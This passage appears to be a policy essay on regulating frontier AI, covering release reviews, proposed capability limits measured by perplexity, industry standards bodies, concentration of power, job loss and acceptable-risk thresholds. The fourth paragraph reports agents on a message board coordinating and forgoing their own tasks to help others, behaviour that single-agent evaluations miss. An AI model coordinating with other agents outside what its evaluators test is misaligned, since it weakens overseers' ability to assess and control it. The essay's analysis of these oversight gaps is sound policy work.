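An authority can judge every model correctly and still have no influence over how fast the industry moves. Each new model may deserve approval if it is only a little more capable than the last and has adequate safeguards, but several such releases in a year could leave society little time to adapt. If every review takes the same amount of time, each launch is delayed equally and releases remain just as frequent.

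Companies have begun to discuss the pace of AI development. Dario Amodei presented legislative proposals on it on 30 November, and hours later OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*. In it, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, propose shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. A developer would have to prove that its safeguards were adequate before its models passed a limit. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that the proposal does not settle who would enforce the limits.

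OpenAI would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories and do not reflect gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published figures come from its internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them. An evaluation authority could help by running the same measurement at every company, but legislators or the companies would still have to choose the limits.

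Without common rules, a company that slows down does not know whether its rivals will do the same, as OpenAI complains about its own pause. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training of its new frontier models by six weeks and said the decision was unrelated to any security incident. Mowshowitz reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027. If their main competitors also joined, slowing down could put a company at less of a disadvantage.

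Some harms arise only when many systems act together. Agents on the message board reached milestones that Wijk and colleagues think a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even if it ran for a very long time. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gain information for the others. An evaluator who tested one agent at a time would have missed this. Evaluators can test groups of agents from one developer, but after release, agents from several companies will interact in combinations that nobody has tested.

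**Concentration of power** can also grow through releases that are each safe. If one company's models run the software of most banks, hospitals and ministries, that company has great influence even if every model behaves perfectly. Altman and Brockman argue that competition helps to prevent this. A release gate tests individual models and does not assess the market, so competition authorities have to address the problem, as do governments, which as buyers can avoid relying on one supplier.

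Job loss is even further from what a safety test measures. A model that did an accountant's work cheaply and without mistakes would pass the test, and the number of accountants who lost their jobs would depend on employers, wages and the demand for accounting. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out lost wages. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, officials would consider effects on workers, but they would have to study the whole labour market to do so. Unemployment insurance, retraining and taxes can help people who lose their jobs, whichever model replaced them.

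Evaluators can estimate a risk, but their tests cannot show how much of it people should accept. Mowshowitz quotes Sean Heelan, who argues that companies should train models only if they can guarantee not to interfere with other businesses or public infrastructure. Mowshowitz would accept some expected damage if the developer could and did pay for all of it, but not if the damage might be unlimited. Heelan's rule would have forbidden the conditions under which OpenAI trained its models in May. Mowshowitz's rule would require someone to estimate the worst possible damage in advance, which is the hardest part of the calculation.

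Regulators in other industries have put numbers on this judgement. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's Health and Safety Executive proposed that the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people at a major industrial site should count as intolerable if it exceeded one in 5,000 per year. The FRONTIER Act covers disasters of about that size but sets no limit on their probability. If legislators adopted the British figure for each AI model, 50 models at the limit would together cause such a disaster about once a century. Evaluators have no reliable way to show that a model meets such a limit. Since many of the possible victims would never have used the models, legislators have a better claim to set the limit than developers or evaluators.
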